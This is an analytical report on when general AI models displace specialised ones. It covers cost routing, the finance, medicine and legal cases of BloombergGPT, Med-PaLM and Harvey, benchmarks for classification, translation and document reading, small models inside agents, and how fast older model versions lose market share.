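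Routing means sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2. An application that could send 90% of its requests to Haiku, at the same length, would pay about 11% of the all-Fable bill. The hard requests would account for about nine tenths of that smaller bill, so further price cuts on Haiku would save little.

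It is hard to know in advance which requests are easy, but an application can try the cheap model on everything, check the answers and pass the failures to the more expensive model. On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America. At that ratio, and before the cost of checking, an application that tried Sol first and passed 30% of its tasks to Astra would spend half as much as one that used only Astra (0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5), and it would spend more only if it passed on over 80%. These figures are calculated from benchmark costs, not measured in a working application. Routing may have been fairly uncommon in 2025, since Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrated their use on a single model.

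Routing can also work against caching, because one model can't use text cached by another. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has a 50,000-token conversation cached and sends the next step to GPT-6.2 Sol. Reading the conversation costs 1 cent on Fable and 10 cents on Sol. Sol's output is $30 per million tokens cheaper, so the switch saves money only if the step produces more than 3,000 output tokens.

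## Why do general models displace specialised ones?

General models displace specialised ones mainly for three reasons. Developers train general models on so much text that the models can become better than a specialised one at its own subject. Developers also spread the cost of development over millions of customers, while the owner of a specialised model usually pays for it alone. And as general models improve, they stop needing some of the scaffolding that applications built around weaker models, and that scaffolding can then hinder them. Cheaper tokens alone give the owner of a specialised model little reason to abandon it, because the owner often pays no token charges.

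### Finance

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model with 50.6 billion weights, described in *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). About half of its training text was financial (363 billion tokens of news, company filings, press releases and finance-related web pages) and half was general. The final run used 512 Nvidia A100 chips for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 of the 1.3 million chip-hours budgeted. On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, against 52 to 54 for three open general models of the time.

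Wu and colleagues calculated that Bloomberg's computing budget would have suited at least 1.1 trillion tokens of training text, but they had only about 700 billion. They could have added more general text, but they wanted at least half of the total to be financial. About 82% of the financial text came from the web and just over 1% from Bloomberg's own writers, so a developer of general models could collect much of the same material.

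OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper. Li, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same five tests, giving it no financial training and at most 20 examples in the prompt (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, 2023).

| Test | Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | Judge the tone of a sentence from financial news | 51 | 86 |
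| FiQA | Judge the tone toward a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 |
| Headlines | Say what a headline reports about the price of gold | 82 | 86 |
| ConvFinQA | Answer linked questions that need sums from an earnings report | 43 | 76 |
| Entity recognition | Find the people, places and organisations in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 averaged 78.7. Its lead on headlines may not be real, because Li and colleagues used a six-category version of the test and Bloomberg used a nine-category one. All the tests were public, so GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the questions. But neither problem easily explains leads as large as 33 and 35 points.

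It is less certain that extra data caused the lead. OpenAI didn't publish the size of GPT-4 or of its training set, and Li and colleagues suggest that model size may be the reason. They found that small models fine-tuned for one task still beat GPT-4 on some tests, including headlines and entity recognition. GPT-4 therefore displaced the large, expensive financial model more clearly than it displaced the small, cheap ones.

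These results are out of date. BloombergGPT's financial training text ends in July 2022, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so the gap between the two companies' models has very likely grown unless Bloomberg has kept retraining its own.

### Medicine

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning a general model, PaLM 2, on about 193,000 medical questions with answers. To answer an exam question, the system wrote 11 draft answers, used them to write 33 improved ones, and chose the most common result. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, up from 67.2% for the previous version, Med-PaLM.

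GPT-4 with ordinary prompts scored 81.4%, and it trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical test sets. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then tried to close the gap by changing only the prompts. Their method, Medprompt, works in three steps:

1. For each exam question, the software finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
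2. Each of the five comes with worked reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote beforehand. The software throws away any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, with an error rate 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's. It beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine test sets, one of them by a single question out of 500, and tied on the ninth. It also used 5 calls per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2.

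Medprompt drew on thousands of medical exam questions with known answers, but Nori and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4. The method itself isn't specific to medicine. It raised scores by an average of 7.3 points in eight tests on other subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, compared with 7.1 points in medicine.

The comparison covered only multiple-choice scores, but Google had also trained Med-PaLM 2 to write long answers to patients' questions. Physicians who judged those answers preferred them to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria. Nori and colleagues warn that multiple-choice scores don't establish how useful a model would be in practice, and that GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions in training.

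*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) attributes the change to scale. Specialised medical training was crucial when models were small, but larger general models have since done better without it. An August 2025 survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, still listed Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% from 2023 as the highest score in the Med-PaLM series, so the series had shown no visible improvement in two years.

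### Who pays for development

At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, Bloomberg's budget of 1.3 million chip-hours comes to $2.6 million, before salaries and data. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop and has 10 million paying customers, so each customer's share is $100. The general model costs nearly 400 times as much to make, but a customer with an ordinary workload pays a tiny fraction of what Bloomberg paid.

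The difference in training costs recurs with every new generation of models. A customer of a general model pays for the next version's training only through the token price, but has to test the new version. The owner of a specialised model has to pay for training again or fall behind. A general model can therefore displace a slightly better specialised one, because the small advantage may not be worth the full cost of maintaining the specialised model.

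A company can avoid some of this by starting from an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. Gabe Pereyra, co-founder of Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, said in Masters of Scale's *How Harvey is reinventing legal work with AI* that Harvey doesn't train models from scratch and only further trains other companies' models.

### Scaffolding that stops helping

Medprompt also includes a small test of prompts written for an older model. Clinicians had written worked examples for Med-PaLM 2's prompts. When Nori and colleagues gave those examples to GPT-4, it scored 83.8% on MedQA, compared with 86.9% when it used examples it had written itself. GPT-4's examples were longer and went through the reasoning in smaller steps. The clinicians' examples still worked better than ordinary prompts, but experts no longer needed to write them.

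Scaffolding can also do harm. In 2026 Harvey ran several models on APEX Agents, a test of long professional tasks, using its own file-access software instead of the test's standard tools. The change raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%. Kimi K3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. An application that switched between these models but kept its scaffolding could lose part of the benefit without anyone realising why. Tursio's old prompts, which failed on newer OpenAI models, are a milder case of the same problem.

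Better models still benefit from scaffolding. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, improved the software that runs models on a legal benchmark by limiting how much text a tool could return, repairing faulty tool calls and reminding the model to produce its output. It reports large gains for both open and closed models, though it sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the result. These changes all compensate for weaknesses that 2026 models evidently still have. Individual pieces of scaffolding become unnecessary over time, and people add new ones as they give models harder jobs.

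A piece can be short-lived. An interviewer for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital described Harvey's early product as a layer between the model and the customer that supplied citations. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, laughed and said that had lasted "for a month or so".

### Harvey's case-law model

Harvey is also the best-documented case of a custom model that general models caught up with. It wanted a system that could research court decisions and cite a case for each statement. According to LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024), Harvey found that neither fine-tuning GPT-4 nor connecting it to a search tool was good enough, so it worked with OpenAI to train a version of the model further on all US case law and combined that version with a search system.

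OpenAI's *Harvey* says this added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Lawyers from 10 large firms compared the custom model's answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and covered more of the relevant cases. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4 had the same search system in this test. If it didn't, the search system may explain some of the preference.

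In September 2024, Harvey's system scored 74% on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test of legal tasks, ahead of the best general models (Harvey, 2024). Eight months later, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models now beat the system it had originally tested, three of them from companies other than OpenAI. It began to offer models from Anthropic and Google and to send each request to whichever model suited it best. Harvey said general models had become better at basic legal reasoning, so its engineers could concentrate on carrying out tasks and on each firm's own knowledge. Work to make up for weak legal reasoning was therefore largely unnecessary.

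Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025), by outside analysts, goes further and says that general models beat Harvey's "fine-tuned legal model" and pushed the company to stop positioning itself around that model. Harvey's announcement doesn't say that it withdrew the case-law model. The benchmark also barely tests the job that model was built for, because case-law research makes up only 8.5% of its litigation tasks, according to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench*. The seven models also ran inside Harvey's own software, with adjustments by Harvey's engineers. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that general models overtook a specialised system at general legal work, and that the application around it survived by changing models.

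General models kept improving on Harvey's BigLaw Bench. GPT-5 scored 89.2% in August 2025 (Artificial Lawyer, *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval*, 2025), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% in July 2026 (Harvey, 2026). By then the test could hardly distinguish the best models. On Harvey's newer and stricter Legal Agent Benchmark, where a model must produce finished work from a client's files, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.5% of the tasks.

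The score is so low because a task counts only if the work meets every one of its criteria, about 50 on average. In results from 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of criteria but completed only 27% of tasks. If the criteria were independent, it would have completed about 15% (0.963⁵⁰). The actual rate is higher because the failures cluster in certain tasks. General models are therefore good at nearly all the parts of this work but still fail to complete most tasks.

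### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The best-known general argument for this pattern, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), long predates these products. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project, computing power seems fixed, so researchers build in human knowledge to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* gives the example of chess, where brute-force search beat programs built on human knowledge.

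Sutton's argument fits scaffolding best. Clinicians' worked examples are human knowledge added to make up for a weak model, and a stronger model made them obsolete within months. The argument fits BloombergGPT less exactly, because Bloomberg used the same general method as OpenAI on a narrower choice of text, and didn't write rules about finance. For the argument to cover that case, a narrow choice of data, like hand-written knowledge, must help only until somebody trains on much more data. That seems plausible, but Sutton's historical examples don't establish it.

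A stronger objection is that companies can add specialised training to a general model, so each better general model is also a better starting point. For example, Med-PaLM's score rose from 67.2% to 86.5% between two versions after Google moved to a better base model. Google also changed the tuning and the prompts, but the better base probably accounts for most of the gain, since an untuned version of GPT-4 had already reached 86.1%, five questions short of Med-PaLM 2.

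Further training of open models has come back into favour in law. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) says the industry had rejected it in the belief that general models would soon make it pointless. The article gives three reasons for the change: data security, better results from specific training, and the arrival of agents that need training in particular workflows.

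Harvey's own attempt is Tenet. In August 2026, Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026) reported that it was competitive with the leading general models on Harvey's tests. Harvey started from Kimi K3 and used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 invented legal assignments. In each one, the model got a short request of the kind a partner might send, a set of client files, and tools to search them and write documents. Another model marked the result against an expert's list of criteria. The training took about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. B300s are several times faster than the A100s that Bloomberg used, so Harvey probably used at least as much computing as Bloomberg. But Harvey used all of it for legal work, because Moonshot had already done Kimi K3's general training.

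Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a gain of 9 percentage points. Some of that gain may be because Harvey wrote the benchmark and designed the training assignments to resemble it. But Tenet also clearly beat Kimi K3 on two benchmarks from other companies that weren't used in its training. The evidence on contracts is much weaker. Harvey reports a gain of 2 points and the best score of any model, but the test set has only 50 tasks, so 2 points is one task.

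Tenet's training added little legal knowledge. On the hard part of a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, the model's score went from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey says isn't statistically significant. The 2024 case-law model had needed 10 billion tokens of court decisions, whereas Tenet's training taught a way of working, probably because the general model already knew most of the law. Pereyra has similarly argued that general models have already learned to some extent from law firms' finished work, because much of it is filed publicly, while the reasoning behind it stays in partners' heads and emails.

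The objection is therefore right that specialised training still helps, but general models can quickly make the same gain. In the November results from Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.1% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, completed 16.3%. That 9-point gain is the same size as Tenet's. The test has only 120 tasks, so both gains are uncertain by several points.

Tenet was second on the benchmark when Harvey announced it. If its 9-point advantage over Kimi K3 carried over to Vals AI's revised version of the test, where Kimi K3 scored 12.9%, Tenet would have scored about 22% in November and come sixth. One of the general models ahead of it, Muse Ember, completed 25% at a listed cost of 12 cents a task, against $4.14 for Kimi K3. (Twelve cents for nearly 10 million tokens is so cheap that it may be a promotional price.)

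General models improve unevenly across fields, which leaves some room for specialised models. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models overall, completed only 5% of the legal tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, so Harvey might gain nothing by moving Tenet to the newer version.

A specialised model also benefits from a better base model only if somebody trains it again. Tuned weights don't work on a new base, so Harvey can't carry Tenet's over, but it can reuse the 1,750 assignments and their marking criteria.

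## Where do specialised models still hold up?

Small specialised models still match or beat general ones at sorting text and reading clean documents, and they come close in translation. General models tend to do better when the buyer needs more than this, such as the data in a chart or a translation that follows a glossary.

### Text classification

The usual specialised model for sorting text into categories is an encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder can't write a reply, but it scores every possible category in one pass over the text, while a general model needs a further pass for every token it writes. The common version of BERT has about 110 million weights, and Kimi K2.6 has roughly 9,000 times as many.

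*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) matched or beat two prompted general models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on accuracy, and were substantially faster and cheaper. On four public test sets, the models classified film reviews by tone (IMDB and SST-2), news stories by topic (AG News) and encyclopedia entries by the type of thing they describe (DBPedia). The results cover three training runs of each encoder, from different random starting points, and six runs of each general model, three with worked examples in the prompt and three without. The encoder timings include a real request to a server on Google's cloud, so the speed comparison is reasonably fair.

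Newer general models might do better, but not by much, because these tests are easy. Encoders already scored above 99% on DBPedia in 2019.

The tests also come with far more labels than most owners have. The public training sets have 25,000 examples for IMDB, about 67,000 for SST-2, 120,000 for AG News and 560,000 for DBPedia. When the categories are few and clearly different, an encoder can often manage with a few hundred examples of each. A complaint sorter with 15 categories and 300 examples of each would need 4,500 labels, or about 38 hours of work at 30 seconds a label. Rare categories take much longer. If only 1% of complaints concern a certain product, somebody has to read about 30,000 complaints to find 300 of them.

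An owner who chooses a general model also needs labelled complaints to measure its accuracy. If its true accuracy is 95%, a test on 500 labelled complaints will usually give a figure within two points of that. This is precise enough to rule out a bad model but not to choose between two good ones.

An owner can also combine the two types of model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a system that sorts free-text survey answers into topics. RoBERTa sorts every answer and gives each a confidence score, and GPT-3.5 takes over when the score is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% (a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones) at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. However, the system can't correct answers that RoBERTa gets wrong with high confidence, because only low-scoring answers go to GPT-3.5.

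At today's prices, the saving from such a system depends almost entirely on which general model it replaces. The example regulator's bill for 994,000 complaints would fall from $36,000 to about $1,600 if it now uses Fable 5.2, but only from $450 to $20 if it now uses Haiku 5.5. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model that sorted text perfectly in He and colleagues' small test, would cost about $62 a year at the cheapest host. With models this cheap, the token savings at this volume are too small to justify an encoder, so it would need to offer better accuracy, speed or privacy.

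### Machine translation

The best evidence on translation comes from WMT, a yearly conference that runs a shared test for translation systems and has people judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. For most of the 16 language pairs that people judged, annotators marked each error and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

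The strongest small open system was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a dedicated translation model. It clearly beat Gemini at translating into Chinese, and its ranking overlapped with Gemini's in three other language pairs.

| Translation from English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
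| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 3.2 | 78.5 |

The dedicated model fell behind mostly in languages with less training text. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators marked them down heavily. In the 11 pairs scored from 0 to 100, leaving out Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai, Gemini averages 86.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 82.5. A business that only translates into major languages could reasonably have chosen either.

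Automatic scoring had produced a very different ranking, with Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. The developers had used two automatic metrics as the reward in training, which can raise a model's scores faster than it improves its translations. The WMT organisers suspect that this explains the discrepancy.

This matters for the 2026 results, because the detailed comparisons below use AI judges. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had GPT-4.1 mini look for errors in every system's translations, before the organisers released the human scores. Averaged over 21 language pairs, three systems were almost level:

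- Wayfinder, with an average rank of 4.5. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists it as an "agentic ensemble-and-postcheck system", so it is more than a single model.
- Lumen, also at 4.5. *Lumen*, its model page, describes a translation model with 14.8 billion weights, built on the open-weight Qwen3-14B.
- GPT-5.5, the general model, at 4.6.

Other general models ranked lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 11.4. Lumen's position is notable for a model small enough for WMT's constrained track, which is limited to open-weight systems with fewer than 20 billion weights (WMT, 2026).

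The judge's rankings were odd, though. It placed machine translations corrected by people first, with a rank of 1.3, but translations that people wrote from scratch ranked only 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may penalise translations less when they stay close to the structure of the original. Dedicated models might also have benefited from being trained against similar judges, as Shy-hunyuan-MT was. The evidence supports placing small translation models near the top, but not the claim that they have caught up with GPT-5.5.

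The older commercial services have held up less well. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepL and Google Translate with a translation model from the AI company Cohere and several general models. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the translations of the WMT 2026 texts, and the remaining tasks used other measures. Higher scores are better in every column.

| System | WMT 2026 texts | Following a glossary | Keeping JSON and HTML intact | A 9,900-word document |
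|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate (Cohere, dedicated) | 83.6 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 (general) | 81.6 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepL NextGen (translation service) | 81.4 | 47.8 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (general) | 79.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 19.4 |
| Command A+ (general, same foundation as North) | 76.5 | 68.7 | 73.7 | 30.5 |
| Google Translate (translation service) | 68.2 | 38.1 | 48.8 | 21.3 |

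DeepL was competitive on ordinary translation and did best on a very long document. It did badly when the request included a glossary or text inside a data format, and a 31-billion-parameter general model did nearly twice as well on the glossary. The test supplied the glossary as a written instruction, which may be unfair to a service that expects it in another form. WMT's 2026 rules count a failure to follow instructions as a translation error, so this weakness will count against such services more than it used to.

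Specialised training clearly helped Cohere, whose translation model beat Command A+ by 7.1 points. But it beat Mistral Large 3 by only 2 points. Cohere also used an AI judge as a reward in training and left models with more than a trillion weights out of the comparison. Its judging method isn't very precise either. When choosing between two translations, with ties allowed, an AI judge agreed with Cohere's human annotators 51% of the time, compared with 45% for xCOMET, an older metric.

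Translation results depend heavily on the choice of test. On an expanded version of the 2024 WMT test, scored with xCOMET, Google Translate got 80.8 and North Small Translate 80.6. Cohere's annotators found a major error in 15.8% of the passages one system translated from the 2024 test and in 24.0% of those it translated from 2026. An owner who last compared translation systems on the 2024 texts may therefore have seen no reason to switch.

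Cost seldom decides the choice between a specialised and a general model at ordinary volumes. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, translating 1,000 words costs about 1.6 cents if the translation is as long as the original and the model does no visible or hidden reasoning. Speed is a better reason to use a specialised model. Cohere trained its model to answer without reasoning because long reasoning makes a translation service slow. In the test, the general models that offer reasoning ran with it switched on.

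### Document reading

Small specialised models have their clearest lead in document reading, as measured on the OmniDocBench benchmark. They turn a picture of a page into text, with the tables, formulas and reading order intact.

Before that, specialised tools had been losing to general models. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) reports edit distances on an early version of the benchmark, where 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means that nothing matches. Four open-source tools scored between 0.42 and 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.32. Developers then built new specialised models by training small vision-language models, which read images and write text, on document pages. By March 2026, GLM-OCR, with 0.9 billion weights, scored 94.6 out of 100 on version 1.5. The *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) lists 90.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 89.2 for Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion weights. *FinixDoc* (2026) notes that general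 models fell furthest behind on tables and reading order.

A model with 0.7 billion weights, described in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), also beat GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 on version 1.6, though it trailed the best dedicated models. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists three dedicated models, each with about a billion weights, that score 96.58, 96.83 and 96.87 on the benchmark's 1,651 pages. The benchmark is close to saturated and may be a poor measure of performance on difficult pages. *FinixDoc* raises the same concern, because most of the pages are relatively clean and suit the way dedicated models work.

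Scores fall on messier pages. On Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder variant, GLM-OCR scored 85.1 and HunyuanOCR-1.5 scored 77.6. The *Logics-Parsing-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives results from a different test, built by the developers of a dedicated parser. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, scored 87.0 and the parser scored 84.9. I give this result extra weight because developers rarely publish a test that their own product loses.

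Many businesses use neither type of model. They rent a document service from a large cloud company, and those services look like the real casualties. *ParseBench* (2026), from April, scores how well a system prepares documents for AI agents:

- Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap general model, scored 71.0 overall.
- Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence scored 59.6, Google's Document AI 50.4 and Amazon's Textract 47.9.
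- LlamaParse, a specialised product, scored 84.9 in its "Agentic" mode and 71.9 in its "Cost Effective" mode. *ParseBench* calls every other product an external baseline, so LlamaParse is evidently the house entry.

Much of the gap comes from charts. The three cloud services scored between 1.4 and 6.0 on extracting data from charts, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.8. But Azure and Textract were much better than Gemini at recording where on the page each piece of text came from (73.8 and 70.4 against 56.0), which may matter more than charts to an auditor checking an invoice.

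General models have improved since then. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a revised test from November whose scores aren't comparable with the first one's, gives the cost of each page as well:

| General model | Score | Cost per page | Cost of a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 6.5 cents | $65,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low effort) | 84.2 | 2.7 cents | $27,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal effort) | 76.6 | 0.9 cents | $9,000 |
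| Muse Ember 1.0 (low effort) | 74.5 | 0.2 cents | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna (low effort) | 73.5 | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low effort) | 69.1 | 0.3 cents | $3,000 |

Opus 5.5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-6 Luna and costs 65 times as much. The newer Luna is better than the older one at a third of the cost, so the cheaper models in the table are also improving quickly.

A firm that runs its own small dedicated model pays for the chip by the hour instead of paying per page. At $3 an hour, the model has to read 46 pages an hour to match the price of Opus 5.5 and 3,000 an hour to match GPT-6 Luna. A model with under a billion weights can probably read that fast, but the firm needs enough pages to keep the chip busy. The dedicated model is therefore much cheaper for reading millions of clean pages accurately, while GPT-6 Luna is a strong competitor at a few thousand pages a month.

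### What the survivors have in common

The specialised models still in use mostly do jobs whose output hasn't changed, such as transcribing a page of text or sorting a mortgage complaint into the mortgage category. When buyers also want charts, glossaries or a formal tone, a specialised model needs new training for each change, while a general model needs only a new sentence in the prompt.

Volume can still justify a specialised model, but only when it is enormous. Suppose a social network screens a billion posts a day at 100 tokens each. Sending them to Haiku 5.5 would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, not counting output tokens. Saving most of that would pay for a team to label examples and maintain an encoder, whereas the regulator's $450 wouldn't pay for an afternoon of labelling.

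Specialised models also hold up in jobs with a strict time limit. A bank that checks a card payment for fraud has to answer while the customer waits at the till, and even one slow reply in a hundred is too many. An encoder on the bank's own server does a fixed amount of work for each payment. A remote general model adds a network trip and shares its chips with other customers, so its slowest replies are harder to predict.

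Private data and offline use favour small models, though not necessarily specialised ones. GLM-OCR's 0.9 billion weights take up about 1.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a phone. Lumen takes up 29.5 gigabytes, but cutting its weights to 4 bits reduces that to about 7.4, which fits on a good laptop. A hospital that can't send records outside its network could also run a general model such as Gemma 4 31B on its own server. Privacy rules out providers that don't release their weights, but it isn't enough reason to choose a specialised model.

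Regulation protects a fixed system most directly. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Using photographs from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, the software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

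The FDA's authorisation of a retina-reading model covers that software for that purpose. A general model that read retinas better in a benchmark couldn't replace it in a clinic until its maker obtained a separate authorisation, with evidence from patients. Any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review too, although since 2022 US law has let the FDA approve a plan for certain changes in advance. This would be very awkward for a provider that replaces its general model every few months. The specialised model is protected only until somebody does the clinical work for a newer system.

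### Small models inside agents

Agents may provide a new use for narrow models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that developers should use small models for most of an agent's steps and call a large one only when necessary. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion weights.

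One argument for using small models in agents is that most of an agent's calls to a model are simple and repetitive, such as choosing a tool, filling in its settings or summarising what came back. The agent's software needs each reply in exactly the right format, and a small model trained on that one format can be more reliable than a large one trained on many. A model with 7 billion weights also costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. And because an agent already divides its work into separate calls, a developer can replace the model behind one call and leave the others alone.

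Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an open-source agent that writes software, and between 40% and 70% in two other agents. These estimates are judgements based on the agents' designs. If 60% of calls moved to a model that costs a twentieth as much, and all calls were the same size, the bill would fall by 57%.

Comparing models on price alone leaves out mistakes, which accumulate over a long task. An agent that takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time finishes without an error about 90% of the time. At 97% a step, that falls to 74%. A small model that is two points less accurate at each step could therefore cost more than it saves, unless the agent can spot its errors and repeat the step.

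Belcak and colleagues also consider the objection that a large provider can run a big model more cheaply than a company can run a small one, because the provider keeps its chips busy. They concede that the answer depends on the case. Each token costs several times more on a chip that is busy only during working hours, so a company with three or four small models, each on its own half-idle chip, could easily lose all the savings from using them.

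Since 2025, cheap general models have become a stronger counterargument than either objection. A developer can send the easy steps to Claude Haiku 5.5 without training a model or renting a chip. Switching models mid-task usually means losing the cached conversation, but this hardly matters at Haiku's prices. Processing a 50,000-token conversation from scratch costs half a cent with Haiku, while reading it from the cache costs a full cent with Fable 5.2. Belcak and colleagues may well be right that most steps don't need a large model, but that doesn't mean those steps need a specialised one.

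Training a specialised model makes most sense where an agent repeats one step in the same format many times. The paper suggests collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples of the step from the agent's own logs and fine-tuning a small model on them, which is a form of distillation. Examples would be easy to find, because if the regulator's ten-call agent handled every complaint, it would make nearly 10 million calls a year and log 100,000 in under four days. The logs would include the larger model's mistakes, so somebody would have to check a sample. The regulator would also have to repeat the training whenever it changed what the step produces.

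## What happens to an application that keeps its old model?

If an application's owner keeps the old model, its answers don't get worse, because its weights never change, and its price rarely changes. But other developers keep moving to newer versions, and the provider usually announces a shutdown date about a year after the model's release. The owner then has to switch models by that date.

### How quickly versions lose their share

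Zhang and colleagues used weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace to measure how fast buyers switch models. They tracked each version's share of buyers' weekly spending, starting four weeks after launch because a new version takes a while to pick up customers. The typical frontier version, meaning one in the top tenth for capability at launch, lost half of its share within twelve weeks of that starting point, three quarters within twenty weeks and 96% within a year.

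Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues estimated this by assuming that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, have constant appeal. Any fall in their combined share then measures how much the alternatives have improved. The estimate depends somewhat on the age cutoff. Rivals' portion of the lost share stays between 76% and 90% for cutoffs from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% at 52 weeks, when the early data contain no versions old enough.

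The developer's own newer versions took 10% to 14%, or about a third if buyers tend to stay with a developer they know. Their effect can be much larger in a single case. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned over 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

A model version could lose share because applications stop using it or because the applications that use it shrink. Zhang and colleagues separated these two causes using records from 277 applications, and found that the whole decline came from applications changing their mix of models. If every application had kept its mix, the frontier versions' share would have risen slightly over their first half-year, because the applications that used them grew slightly faster than the rest.

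That is some evidence against the idea that an application on an older model loses customers to competitors that upgrade. The evidence is indirect because most of these applications were changing models too. Such losses seem likely for a coding tool, whose users notice when it fails, and less likely for a complaint sorter that nobody outside the regulator sees. The sales data cover developers choosing models, not people choosing applications, so they don't measure how many customers an application loses by keeping its old model.

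### Why programming changes fastest

The speed of the decline depends heavily on what buyers use the model for. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a model of how buyers choose. An extra unit of capability multiplies a version's share, relative to a rival's, by e^θ, where θ is how sensitive buyers are to capability. (A unit is one standard deviation across the models on sale.) If the rivals improve by g units in a year and the old version stands still, then:

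yearly fall in log share = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here s is the version's own share, which is small for most versions. In programming, θ is 3.03 and g is 1.04, so the log of the old version's share falls by about 3.15. The version, though unchanged, ends the year with about 1/23 of its former share. The table compares the formula's prediction with the actual decline for frontier versions in six uses.

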